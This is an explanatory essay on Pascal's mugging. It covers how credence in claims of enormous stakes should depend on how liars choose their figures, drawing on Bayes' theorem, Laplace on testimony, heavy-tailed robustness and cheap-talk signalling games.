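# How much to believe a claim of enormous stakes when its source may be a manipulator

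## What a claim of high stakes does to a decision

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A mugger asks a man named Pascal for his wallet and promises in return to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, and puts the probability that the mugger has the powers and will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. If he values each happy day equally, the offer is worth 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days on average, and the wallet is worth only one happy day to him. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

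*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) told the story as a three-page dialogue. The title alludes to the wager of Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that eternal life with God has infinite value, so anyone who gives God's existence any probability above zero should bet on it. Many critics have blamed the wager's odd conclusion on the strange behavior of infinite quantities. Bostrom's version contains no infinite quantities, and when the fictional Pascal worries about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that the powers on offer are finite.

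*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) introduced the name two years before Bostrom's dialogue. Bostrom's mugger makes an offer, while Yudkowsky's makes a threat: a stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem for an AI that gives simpler hypotheses higher probability (a complexity-based prior, which a later section takes up), because a few symbols can describe a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. A person would probably laugh and walk away, but a program that really ran on such a rule would act on whatever the calculation gave.

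A stake claim is an assertion that a stated, usually very large, amount of value depends on what the hearer does next. The sender makes the claim, and the receiver has to decide what to believe and do about it. Stake claims need not involve magic. Fundraisers, doctors, generals and confidence tricksters all make them, and some are true.

### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is 10⁻¹⁶. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $200. Its expected value in money is $50 + $90 + $40, or $180. According to expected utility theory, the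 prevailing account of rational choice, a rational person ranks acts by this kind of sum, with the money replaced by a number for how much each outcome matters to that person.

A claim of high stakes presents the receiver with an outcome of a certain size, and it may also change the receiver's credence that the outcome is real. Bayes' theorem is the rule for changing credences, and it is easiest to use with odds. The posterior odds, which are the odds after the evidence arrives, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds express the credence held before the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

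Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a thief is about to empty her bank account today, so her prior odds are 1 to 999. A caller then tells her that this is happening. She judges that such a call is ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. Her posterior odds are therefore 10 to 999, and her credence has risen from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. If the account holds $5,000, her expected loss has risen from $5 to about $50. A precaution that takes $20 worth of her time and trouble was not worth taking before the call but is worth taking after it, although she still thinks the warning is almost certainly false.

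The call can change her credence only through that factor of ten. In general, likelihood ratios carry the full import of the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. The caller's urgent tone matters only if people with a true warning sound urgent more often than people with a false one. If fraudsters made such calls just as often when accounts are safe as banks do when accounts are in danger, the ratio would be 1 and her credence should not change. How extraordinary a claim is matters separately, through the prior. A hypothesis that starts at one in a billion needs far stronger evidence to become believable than one that starts at one in 1,000.

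Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is already a posterior, because he names it after hearing the mugger out. The mugger argues that his bare assertion surely counts "at least a little bit" in its own favour. At probabilities this small, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so a likelihood ratio multiplies the expected value of the offer by almost exactly that ratio. If Pascal had taken the mugger's conduct as evidence against the promise, with a likelihood ratio of one tenth, his credence would have fallen to 10⁻¹⁷, and the offer would still have had an expected value of 10 units, for a wallet worth 1.

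### Honesty, size and influence

A claim of high stakes raises three separate questions: whether the speaker is honest, how large any stakes are, and whether the receiver's act would change the outcome. People often reduce these to whether they believe the speaker.

A speaker can tell the truth about a danger and lie about its scale. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that a mugger who really could destroy a hidden population, and for whom five dollars was a fair price, would do better to exaggerate the number of victims and ask for six dollars, or ten. The stakes can also be real when the speaker is dishonest. The caller in the bank example may be a thief on a day when a different thief has the account details. An honest speaker may also be mistaken. The receiver needs to estimate how likely it is that the stakes exist, and the speaker's honesty is one input to that estimate.

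Influence is the easiest of the three to forget. In an ordinary promise the speaker controls the payoff, so believing the promise already includes believing that payment will bring the reward. Bostrom's Pascal assigns a credence of 10⁻¹⁵ to the mugger having the powers and 10⁻¹⁶ to his having them and using them as promised. Pascal never asks whether the happy days might arrive if he kept his wallet, and in that story he hardly needs to. A threat is less clear. Under Yudkowsky's post, another commenter objected that the stranger might kill the people even after getting the five dollars, or spare them without it. The commenter's more realistic example was a man with a bomb in a school, where what matters is whether handing over money makes him more or less likely to light the fuse, which the size of the threat doesn't determine.

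Yudkowsky answered that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly. An agent that calculated both probabilities would have no reason to find them equal to the last decimal place, and any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would swamp everything else the agent cared about. The arithmetic is right, and it means that the choice of whether to pay would depend on which probability was larger, which no human could judge with any confidence.

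When the speaker is only reporting on the world, the listener needs to estimate separately the probability that their own action would affect the outcome. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) moves the scene to a present-day pub, where a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for the price of a pint and appeals to facts about humanity's long-term future that are plausible in themselves. The descendant multiplies a credence of one in a billion by a credence of one in a million. One of these is his credence that his £2 could make the difference.

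Leaving influence out can cause a large error. Suppose a receiver has a credence of one in 1,000 that a danger is real. If it is real, a million units are at stake, and acting would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The act is then worth 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 units. A receiver who implicitly assumed that acting would certainly prevent the disaster would value it at 1,000 units.

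### What the claim has to achieve

How much a sender must accomplish depends on how the receiver values outcomes.

Bostrom's Pascal is a receiver with unbounded value. For him 2,000 happy days are always twice as good as 1,000, and he neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel in which Pascal tells a friend named Arnauld about the encounter, writes Pascal's rule as p·u > 1, meaning that he accepts if his credence multiplied by the promised units exceeds the one unit his wallet is worth. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the break-even promise is 10¹⁶ days. Bostrom's mugger proposes that figure as a fair deal, then raises it a hundredfold. A sender does not need to be convincing to win over this kind of receiver because, as Russell quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, some offer is large enough for any probability above zero.

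If a receiver's values are bounded, further good adds less and less past some point, and the total never exceeds a fixed ceiling. *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives a simple case, though Smith, who wrote it, thinks it has serious drawbacks as a view about morality. One person's headache has a value of −1, two people's headaches together −1½, three people's −1¾, and so on toward −2, which the total never reaches. Ten headaches come within 0.002 of that limit, so a threat of a billion headaches is hardly worse than a threat of ten. Such a receiver has reason to accept an offer only if his credence multiplied by the ceiling exceeds the value of what he would give up. If it doesn't, a larger promise makes no difference. Suppose Pascal's ceiling is a billion units, his wallet is worth one unit, and his credence stays at 10⁻¹⁶. The best possible offer is then worth a ten-millionth of his wallet,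 and the mugger would have to raise Pascal's credence more than ten-million-fold to make the offer worth accepting.

Some philosophers, including Vann McGee, hold that rational value must be bounded anyway, because unbounded value produces paradoxes even in coin-flipping games. A bound protects the receiver only if it is low enough. With a ceiling of 10¹⁸, Pascal still loses his wallet. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post points out that someone whose best and worst outcomes differ in value by a factor of X can be persuaded to stake a great deal on events with a probability of 1/X. A low ceiling gives that protection but also makes the receiver nearly indifferent between a large catastrophe and a much larger one, even when the warning is true.

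Strict priority is a ranking in which any gain in a higher value outweighs every gain in a lower one. For instance, someone might hold that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one innocent life. Smith models this by scoring each outcome on two scales, lives and headaches, and comparing headaches only when the lives scores are tied. But if driving to the pharmacy to get a friend painkillers carries a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, the lives scores are not tied, and the friend has to go without. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls this the Zero Risk Tolerance View and observes that nearly everything has some probability above zero, so the lower value would almost never affect a decision.

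A sender does not need large numbers to persuade such a receiver. The sender only has to mention the higher value and leave the receiver thinking that compliance is slightly more likely to protect that value than to harm it. The receiver will then comply whatever lower goods this sacrifices, whether the difference in probability is one in ten or one in 10³⁰.

### The speaker sets the number

Someone who makes a claim about stakes can study the receiver before choosing a figure, whereas in most decisions under uncertainty the size of the stakes does not depend on the person deciding. A flood, for example, does not rise because a town has built a higher wall. Bostrom's mugger first offers ordinary money and fails, because Pascal trusts a promise of 20,000 livres less than a promise of 100. The mugger then asks how low Pascal's credence in the magic powers is, and decides what to promise only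 after hearing the answer. The quantity he offers is the reciprocal of Pascal's credence, with a margin added.

Russell's Arnauld warns of a gang that preys on people with unbounded utility functions. Its members ask each victim for a utility function and a credence that the gang will deliver, then promise enough to make paying the better choice in expectation. A member might offer an expected return of fifty percent by promising 1.5/p days to a victim whose credence is p. A victim with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ is promised 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, and one who is ten thousand times more sceptical is promised 1.5 × 10²⁰. Both calculate an expected value of 1.5 days for a wallet worth 1 day, and both pay. Greater scepticism only leads the gang to promise more, which it can do just as easily. When Russell's Pascal is told that at this rate he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, he is delighted at the prospect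 of another surplus.

The other kinds of receiver call for different preparation. A sender who learns that someone's value has a ceiling can claim stakes that reach it and spend the remaining effort on being believed. If the receiver has strict priorities, the sender needs to find out which value ranks highest. Bostrom's mugger does a little of this too. When Pascal hesitates because he is trying to be a good Christian, the talk turns at once from happy days to the very many orphans in the Seventh Dimension who would benefit from the foreign currency.

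The number in a claim of high stakes may reflect what is actually at stake or what the speaker thinks will persuade the listener, and the wording is the same in either case. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own refusal to pay came from an instinct against arguments that "anyone could make". This is such an argument, because the mugger needs no evidence, powers or gun, only a rough idea of how the listener weighs stakes.

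## When a larger claim is a less believable one

An honest figure and an invented one can look the same, but someone who knows something about how liars choose their numbers can do better than guess. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), using the example of a witness to a lottery draw.

### Laplace's witness

Laplace imagines an urn of 1,000 numbered tickets from which one is drawn. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. The probability that 79 was drawn and the witness reported it truthfully is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. If the witness is lying, one of the other 999 tickets was drawn and the witness picked 79 from the 999 wrong numbers. Assuming a liar has no reason to prefer one wrong number to another, the probability of this is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999, or 1 in 10,000. The announcement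 is nine times as likely to be true as false, so the receiver's credence should be 90 percent. The long odds against 79 don't change this, because they lower the probability of a true report of 79 and a false one by the same factor.

Now suppose the witness has money on number 79 and names it one time in nine when lying. The probability of a false report of 79 rises to 111 in 10,000, and the receiver's credence falls to 9/120, or 7.5 percent. Laplace adds that the bet also makes the witness more likely to tell the truth if 79 did come up, but this can raise the credence to at most 10/121, about 8.3 percent. If the witness named 79 in every lie, the credence would be 9/1,008, or 0.9 percent. Laplace got the same 0.9 percent from an urn with 999 black balls and one white, where a witness who lies about a black ball has to say "white", so every such lie is a report of the improbable outcome.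 With a million balls, one of them white, the credence is about one in 111,000.

The witness lies one time in ten in all of these cases. Only the liar's choice of number differs, and a receiver seldom knows much about that. In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his technical treatise on probability, Laplace warned that lies may not be spread evenly, and thought it would be very difficult to put a witness's particular motives into a formula.

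Laplace was entering an older dispute about miracles. In "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony being false would be more miraculous than the event. Richard Price, a minister, replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767). Price had earlier edited for publication the essay by Thomas Bayes that gave Bayes' theorem its name, and Stigler (2013), in *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, argues that he intended from the beginning to use it against Hume. Price pointed out that ordinary testimony overcomes enormous odds every day. The odds against any particular lottery result are immense, yet people rightly believe the newspaper that prints it.

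Price was right about lotteries but carried the point too far. He held that a report from a witness who is mistaken one time in ten gives odds of nine to one for any event the senses can judge, even the drawing of the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones. Laplace's method gives that report a credence of only one in twelve, because a mistake about any of the 99 white balls produces the same report. Price did see that motives matter. He wrote that people would at once believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally improbable, because someone who wants to surprise people has a reason to say 1. Hume agreed that motive matters, but he and Price disagreed about how often it had influenced reports. Hume thought the temptation to appear a prophet made false reports more common about religious miracles than about anything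 else.

Price also thought that Hume underrated the force of several independent witnesses. That force again depends on how liars choose what to say. When two of Laplace's witnesses both announce 79, and liars choose evenly among the wrong numbers, the odds that 79 came up are about 81,000 to one, because two liars would rarely pick the same number. If every liar names 79, the credence that it came up is only 7.5 percent, even with both witnesses agreeing.

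*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* also discusses Pascal's wager, in which witnesses promise, on divine authority, an infinity of happy lives to those who obey. Laplace compares them to a witness who announces that the highest number was drawn from an urn and has much to gain from announcing it. Suppose each number stands for that many happy lives, the highest is n, and the witness lies one time in ten and names the highest number in half of those lies. The credence that the announcement is true is then 18/(17 + n), which is 1.8 percent when n is 1,000 and 0.0018 percent when n is a million. The expected number of lives, n times this credence, never reaches 18. Laplace concluded that the infinity disappears from the product and that this destroys Pascal's argument.

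It removes the infinity but leaves an offer worth nearly 18 happy lives, and a person might well agree to obey in exchange for that. The offer becomes poor only if the receiver also trusts the witnesses much less. If they told the truth one time in 1,000, a very large promise would be worth about 0.002 of a life. The calculation assumes that every number up to n was equally probable before anyone spoke, so the probability of an honest announcement of n shrinks as fast as n grows.

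### Comparing two tails

The same reasoning covers stakes of any size. Suppose that a share e of sources are strategic and lie, while the rest are honest and report the true stakes. Let f(x) be the density of true stakes, meaning how thickly they cluster around each size x, and let g(x) be the density of the sizes that liars name. By Bayes' theorem,

P(true | claim of x) = (1 − e)f(x) / [(1 − e)f(x) + e·g(x)].

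The odds that the claim is true are (1 − e)/e multiplied by f(x)/g(x). The first factor measures how honest sources are in general and doesn't depend on the size of the claim. The second measures how much more often honest sources state a figure of that size than liars do.

How believable very large claims are therefore depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how fast each density shrinks as x grows. Take e = 0.1 and f(x) = 2/x³ for x ≥ 1, so that one true stake in 100 exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 1,000. The table gives the results for five kinds of liar, from the most restrained to the most extravagant.

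| Density of lies, g(x) | Credence in a claim of x | At x = 100 | At x = 1,000,000 | Credence × size at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/x⁴ | 6x/(6x + 1) | 99.8% | over 99.99% | about 1,000,000 |
| 2/x³ (same as truth) | 9/10 | 90% | 90% | 900,000 |
| 1.5/x^2.5 | 12/(12 + √x) | 55% | 1.2% | about 11,900 |
| 1/x² | 18/(18 + x) | 15% | 0.0018% | just under 18 |
| 0.5/x^1.5 | 36/(36 + x^1.5) | 3.5% | 0.0000036% | 0.04 |

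If lies follow g(x) = 1/x², one lie in 1,000 exceeds 1,000 units, compared with one true stake in a million. The receiver should give a claim of 18 units a credence of one half, and larger claims progressively less. Credence multiplied by size then approaches 18 from below as the claim grows, as in Laplace's answer to Pascal. If lies instead have the same distribution as the truth, a claim's size is no evidence of whether its source is honest. Credence stays at 90 percent, and the expected stakes grow without limit as the claim grows.

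If lies become rare faster than true claims as the size of the claim increases, a larger claim is more credible. This is probably common. An employee who invents business expenses has good reason to keep them below the amount that triggers a check, so a very large expense claim may well be honest.

In the middle row, credence falls toward zero as the claim grows, but more slowly than the size increases, so the expected stakes (credence multiplied by size) keep rising. A receiver whose values are unbounded would still do whatever the source demanded if the claim were large enough. To keep the expected stakes below a fixed limit, g(x)/f(x) has to grow at least in proportion to x, and the row for 1/x² is the borderline case. If liars favor large claims even more strongly, as in the last row, the expected stakes rise at first, peak at a claim of about 17 units, and then fall toward zero.

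The limit depends on how honest sources are in general. In the borderline case it is 2(1 − e)/e, where e is the share of sources that lie, so it is 18 when one source in ten lies. If 999 in 1,000 lie, which is too low a share for strangers who claim magic powers, the limit is about 0.002. Bostrom's Pascal could then refuse to give up a wallet worth one unit whatever he was promised, even with no upper bound on how much he values outcomes. Every row needs a small correction, because a danger may exist even when the person reporting it is lying. If a liar's figure is unrelated to the facts, the receiver falls back on the average true stake, which is 2 units here.

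For ordinary claims a receiver can sometimes estimate both tails from records. An insurer knows roughly how large genuine losses are and how large the fraudulent claims it has caught were, although frauds it missed may look different. Nobody has such a record for threats to simulated populations, and for these the shape of f is itself in dispute. The complexity-based prior in Yudkowsky's puzzle favours figures with short descriptions, and those are also roughly the figures that a liar can utter. If a being outside the Matrix could kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people as easily as a liar could say so, the two densities would fall off together, and the huge number would not count against the speaker. (The leverage penalty, a later proposal, attacks the same problem by making f itself shrink with the number of people affected.)

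True counts are rarely neat numbers. A process that really killed a vast population would be unlikely to kill exactly 3↑↑↑↑3 people, while someone inventing a number would naturally choose one that is easy to say. Similarly, a price of $945,234,567 for a company looks less invented than $1,000,000,000. A neat number is only modest evidence of invention, since honest people round their figures too and a careful liar can add digits. The evidence is weaker still against a mugger who claims to choose the number of victims, because a real killer could choose a neat one.

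### Extreme observations in statistics

Statisticians face a similar problem with measurement errors instead of lies. Suppose an analyst expects a quantity to be near 0, give or take 1, and a measurement with the same typical error comes back as 100. If both the prior and the errors follow the normal distribution, whose tails shrink extremely fast, the updated estimate is 50. Neither the prior nor the measurement supports a value anywhere near 50. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) calls this an undesirable compromise. The estimate moves so far toward the measurement because an error of 100 is almost impossible under a normal distribution.

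If the errors instead follow the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, whose density shrinks only as 1/x², the same measurement moves the estimate from 0 to about 0.02. A measurement of 1,000 would move it by about 0.002. Beyond a certain point, a measurement has less effect the further it lies from what the analyst expected, because a large error becomes a much better explanation than a true value that extreme.

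Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, credit Bruno de Finetti with the observation in 1961 and Dennis Lindley with a description of it in 1968. Dawid (1973) then gave conditions under which a Bayesian estimate rejects a sufficiently distant outlier, and O'Hagan (1979) gave others that are easier to check. The theory also covers the opposite case, in which the analyst abandons the prior. When a prior and a data point conflict, the one with the lighter tail prevails, so this happens when the prior is heavy-tailed and the errors are light-tailed. The same comparison of tails applies to f and g. The analyst who follows the data corresponds to the table's first row, where lies have the lighter tail and a huge claim is almost certainly true.

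Andrade and O'Hagan measure the weight of a tail by the power at which it shrinks. O'Hagan calls this measure "credence", meaning how far the analyst is prepared to believe one source rather than another when the two conflict. Unlike credence in the sense used so far, it is not a probability. When several observations agree, their powers add. A prior with a tail of 1/x³ overrides one observation with a tail of 1/x², but two such observations that agree have a combined power of 4 and override the prior. As with Price's witnesses, the errors must be independent, so two people repeating the same rumour count as one observation.

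Rejection can also be incomplete. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that if the unknown quantity is a scale, meaning the typical size of something rather than its position, an extreme observation keeps some influence however far out it lies. For example, if the analyst's prior for the typical size is an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and observations have a tail of 1/x², the estimate of the typical size rises toward 2 as a single observation grows. An observation of a trillion has practically the same effect as one of a billion. This may be the more useful model for claims about stakes, since a receiver who hears an enormous figure may reasonably raise their estimate somewhat without raising it in proportion to the figure.

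The mathematical support is strongest for simple cases. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed fifty years of this work and found proofs for a range of basic models, but none for models nearly as complex as those statisticians routinely use. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) adds a more recent proof for linear regression. Unlike a manipulator, a measuring instrument has no stake in the analyst's conclusion, so its errors will not move closer to the plausible range because the analyst has started to ignore extreme ones.

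### The outbidding argument

One proposed solution to Pascal's mugging relies entirely on the mugger's motives. If the reasoning in the puzzle were sound, the largest threat would win the money, so muggers would compete to name the largest number. The greater the threatened harm, therefore, the more likely it is that the mugger is trying to outbid rivals. For huge threats this probability approaches one, and the probability that the threat is true approaches zero. On this view, the claim even leaves its hearer with less reason to believe in the harm than if nobody had made it, and paying the mugger eventually becomes more likely to cause the calamity than refusing.

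The opening steps are a case of the credibility formula. They hold if the numbers outbidders claim have a heavier tail than the numbers in true threats. This is plausible where real power has limits, because a person with a real bomb can truthfully threaten only so many people, while an outbidder can say any number. It is less plausible for a being with unlimited powers, who could carry out the threat and would have the same reason to outbid rivals. Even where the steps hold, they show only that credence falls toward zero, which also happens in the table's middle row, where the expected stakes keep growing. To protect a receiver with unbounded value, the argument would have to show that credence falls at least as fast as the threat grows, but it gives no rate for that fall.

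The claim that a threat can lower belief needs further support. When all of Laplace's liars name 79, the announcement should raise credence in 79 from 0.1 percent to only 0.9 percent. The report is nearly worthless as a guide, but it is still evidence for 79. The same holds throughout the tail model, because liars there pick their figures without regard to the facts, and a false report chosen that way can't make the reported figure less likely than it already was.

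Testimony lowers belief when people make the claim more often if it is false than if it is true. In an example from Laplace, an urn holds two tickets, and a witness who tells the truth four times in ten announces that number 1 was drawn. The announcement lowers the probability of number 1 from 50 to 40 percent. With three tickets, it would raise the probability from 33 to 40 percent. A mugger's claim to godlike powers might meet the condition for lowering belief if beings with such powers hardly ever need five dollars, so that cranks demand it more often than they do. But the mugger can offset any fixed likelihood ratio by promising more, so the ratio would have to keep shrinking as the promise grew.

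The final step, that paying is more likely to bring on the disaster than refusing, does not follow. In the urn with two tickets, doubting a report of number 1 means believing in number 2, because those are the only possibilities. In the mugging, it is also possible that nothing happens whatever the hearer does, and nearly all the credence taken from the threat goes to that possibility. A liar who wants five dollars has no evident reason to cause the disaster because he was paid. The step would also imply, implausibly, that a hearer with unbounded value should give up almost anything to avoid handing over the money.

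The argument still shows that some numbers are typical of people who are trying to win, and that a receiver should ask how typical. The answer can change with the sender's skill. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a forum post on how to form beliefs when the other party may be an attacker, proposes that a good rule should heavily penalise claims from attackers less intelligent than the receiver, and accepts that a vastly more intelligent attacker would be indistinguishable from no attacker. In the formula, that attacker is a liar who has learned the distribution of true stakes and draws lies from it, so f(x)/g(x) equals 1 at every size and the receiver can judge the claim only by the general rate of lying.

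## Free claims from a source that gains by exaggerating

The credibility formula assumes that liars choose their figures in the same way whatever receivers believe. But a manipulator who notices that people have stopped believing claims of a million units will name another figure, and receivers who notice the change will adjust their discount again. Game theorists study the points where this mutual adjustment can stop, called equilibria. In an equilibrium, no party gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In a conversation, this means that the sender knows how the receiver reacts to each message and sends the one that brings the best reaction for the sender. The receiver knows which messages the sender uses in which circumstances, updates by Bayes' theorem, and then does what is best given the result.

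A stranger's statement about stakes is usually cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by making it and the receiver cannot check it. Cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says and the sender, whose words have no effect, says the same thing whatever the truth is. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. It is harder to determine when the two can do better than babbling.

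### A sender who wants slightly too much help

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved this problem for a sender who is biased but not completely at odds with the receiver. In an example of their model, a local official knows how serious a shortage is, and a distant donor knows only that its seriousness, s, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The donor wants to send help equal to s, while the official wants s + b, and the donor knows the bias b. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the help sent and the help they wanted, so the donor does best to send the average of the values of s that are still possible, which is 0.5 if the donor learns nothing.

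Suppose b is 0.1 and the official reports exact figures. If the donor believes them, an official who sees 0.4 will report 0.5 and get exactly the help they want. A donor who expects this will subtract 0.1 from every report, so the official will add 0.2, the donor will subtract 0.2, and so on until every report is at the top of the scale. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model, the professor gives the example of an interventionist adviser who never admits to favoring intervention and instead tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious.

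Now suppose that the official says only "small" when s is below 0.3 and "large" when it is above. The donor responds by sending the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". An official who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so this official doesn't care which word to use. An official who sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, and so prefers to say "small". One who sees 0.5 wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.65, and so prefers to say "large". The official has no reason to lie, and the donor has no reason to respond differently.

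Rough words work here because they rule out small lies. With exact figures, an official who sees 0.2 can get 0.3 by overstating slightly. With only two words to choose from, the only lie available would bring 0.65, much more help than this official wants. The official may still quote a precise figure, but the donor will understand any high figure only as "large".

At this level of bias, the official can credibly use only two words. Take two neighboring ranges, the lower of width L and the upper of width R. The donor's two responses lie L/2 below the boundary and R/2 above it, and an official at the boundary wants help that is b above it. The official is indifferent when L/2 + b = R/2 − b, so R must equal L + 4b. Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below. When b is 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale has a width of only 1, so only two ranges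 fit, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7. When b is 1/4, the upper range would have to be a full unit wider than the lower one, which leaves the lower one no width, so only babbling remains at that bias or above.

| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Range covered by the highest message | Donor's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.13 |
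| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

Because the ranges widen toward the top, the highest claim is always the vaguest. Even an official with a bias of 0.01, who can make six distinctions lower down, cannot credibly distinguish a shortage of 0.75 from one of 0.95. So the receiver learns least about the size of the stakes when they are large. If the sender wanted less help than the receiver wished to give, the lowest claims would be the vaguest.

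The donor's distrust hurts the official too. At a bias of 0.1, moving from babbling to two words cuts the donor's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the official's from 0.093 to 0.041. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the truth, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, and that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. But the parties may not reach that equilibrium, because it is also an equilibrium for the donor to ignore officials and for officials to choose their words carelessly. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, notes that the standard tests for ruling out implausible equilibria cannot rule out any in cheap-talk games, and proposes a new test that can sometimes choose among them.

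### A sender who always wants more

The official's honesty depends on not wanting too much help. Pascal's mugger wants as much money as possible, so he would never think a payment too large, whether the threatened disaster is real or invented.

If a source always gains from a larger response, its free claims about a single quantity collapse into babbling. If two messages brought different responses, every sender would choose the one that brought the larger response. The receiver would then hear the same message whatever the truth was, and would learn nothing from it. On a scale that ends at 1, exaggeration stops at 1. The mugger's numbers have no upper limit, so if the receiver's response kept rising with the number, the mugger would always have a reason to name a larger one. An equilibrium is possible only if naming a larger number eventually no longer benefits the mugger.

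Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, prove a version of this result for two hostile groups. A normal group will keep the peace if it is confident enough that the other side will, and a bad group always attacks. Before the two sides act, a member of one group can send a free message to a member of the other. A normal sender wants the receiver to hold back because that makes peace possible, and a bad sender wants the same because it gains more by attacking an undefended victim. Since both types want the same response, every equilibrium is "babbling", meaning that the message gives the receiver no information about the sender's type. A peaceful sender can't convince the receiver even by telling the truth, because an aggressor would send the same message.

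Babbling means that the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a receiver with unbounded value already had some reason to hand wallets to strangers, the claim makes that reason no stronger or weaker. The result also depends on every sender choosing words for their effect. If some people tell the truth regardless of the consequences, their words can carry information.

Small costs can also help. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that some information returns if the friendly message costs bad groups very slightly more than it costs normal ones. Their construction has a gap, because when the costs are small a normal sender's best move after the friendly message is still to attack, and a receiver who understood that would never hold back. The principle does hold in a simpler game. Suppose that one caller in three has a real emergency, and that the receiver is willing to help only if the credence in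 the emergency is at least one half. Help is worth 100 units to any caller. Putting the request in writing costs a genuine caller half a unit and a false caller one unit. In one equilibrium, all the genuine callers write and so do half of the false ones. A written request then raises the receiver's credence from one third to one half, and the lack of one lowers it to zero. The receiver, who is now indifferent, helps one writer in 100. At that rate writing is worth exactly its cost to false callers and more than its cost to genuine ones. If the receiver helped any more often, all the false callers would write and the request would lose its meaning. A tiny difference in cost restores some information, then, but the receiver can give only a tiny response to it. (A later section takes up claims with larger costs.)

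### Comparisons and confessions against interest

A sender whose wishes do not depend on the truth can still say something useful when there are two or more things to talk about. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* gives the example of a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The seriousness of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the network wants its audience to think both are as serious as possible. The audience will ignore the claim that a scandal is enormous. But if the network says which scandal is worse, the audience raises its estimate of that one from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers its estimate of the other to 1/3. If the network gains equally from both scandals, it gains the same whichever one it ranks as worse, so it has no reason to lie about the ranking and the audience can believe it.

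This simple comparison fails when the network gains more from one scandal than the other. If outrage over the first is worth four times as much to it as outrage over the second, it will always call the first one worse when the audience takes it at its word. An audience that knows the bias can correct for it. In equilibrium, the network plays up the second scandal whenever its seriousness exceeds about 0.32 plus 0.36 times the seriousness of the first. Playing up the first scandal then raises the audience's estimate of its seriousness only from 0.50 to 0.56, while playing up the second raises the estimate for the second from 0.50 to 0.74. With the estimate for the first scandal counted four times, the two estimates add up to 2.5 whichever scandal the network plays up, so it again has no reason to lie.

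Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some comparison of this kind is always credible if the sender has information on at least two matters and the receiver knows what the sender wants. If the sender's total gain is the sum of its gains from each matter, it can eventually reveal almost everything except one combination of the quantities. For a charity that gains equally from concern about each of ten causes, that combination is the total. The charity can credibly rank the causes, in principle in great detail, but its free claims cannot raise a donor's estimate of how serious the causes are altogether. A mugger who makes a single threat cannot gain credibility this way because he has nothing to rank it against.

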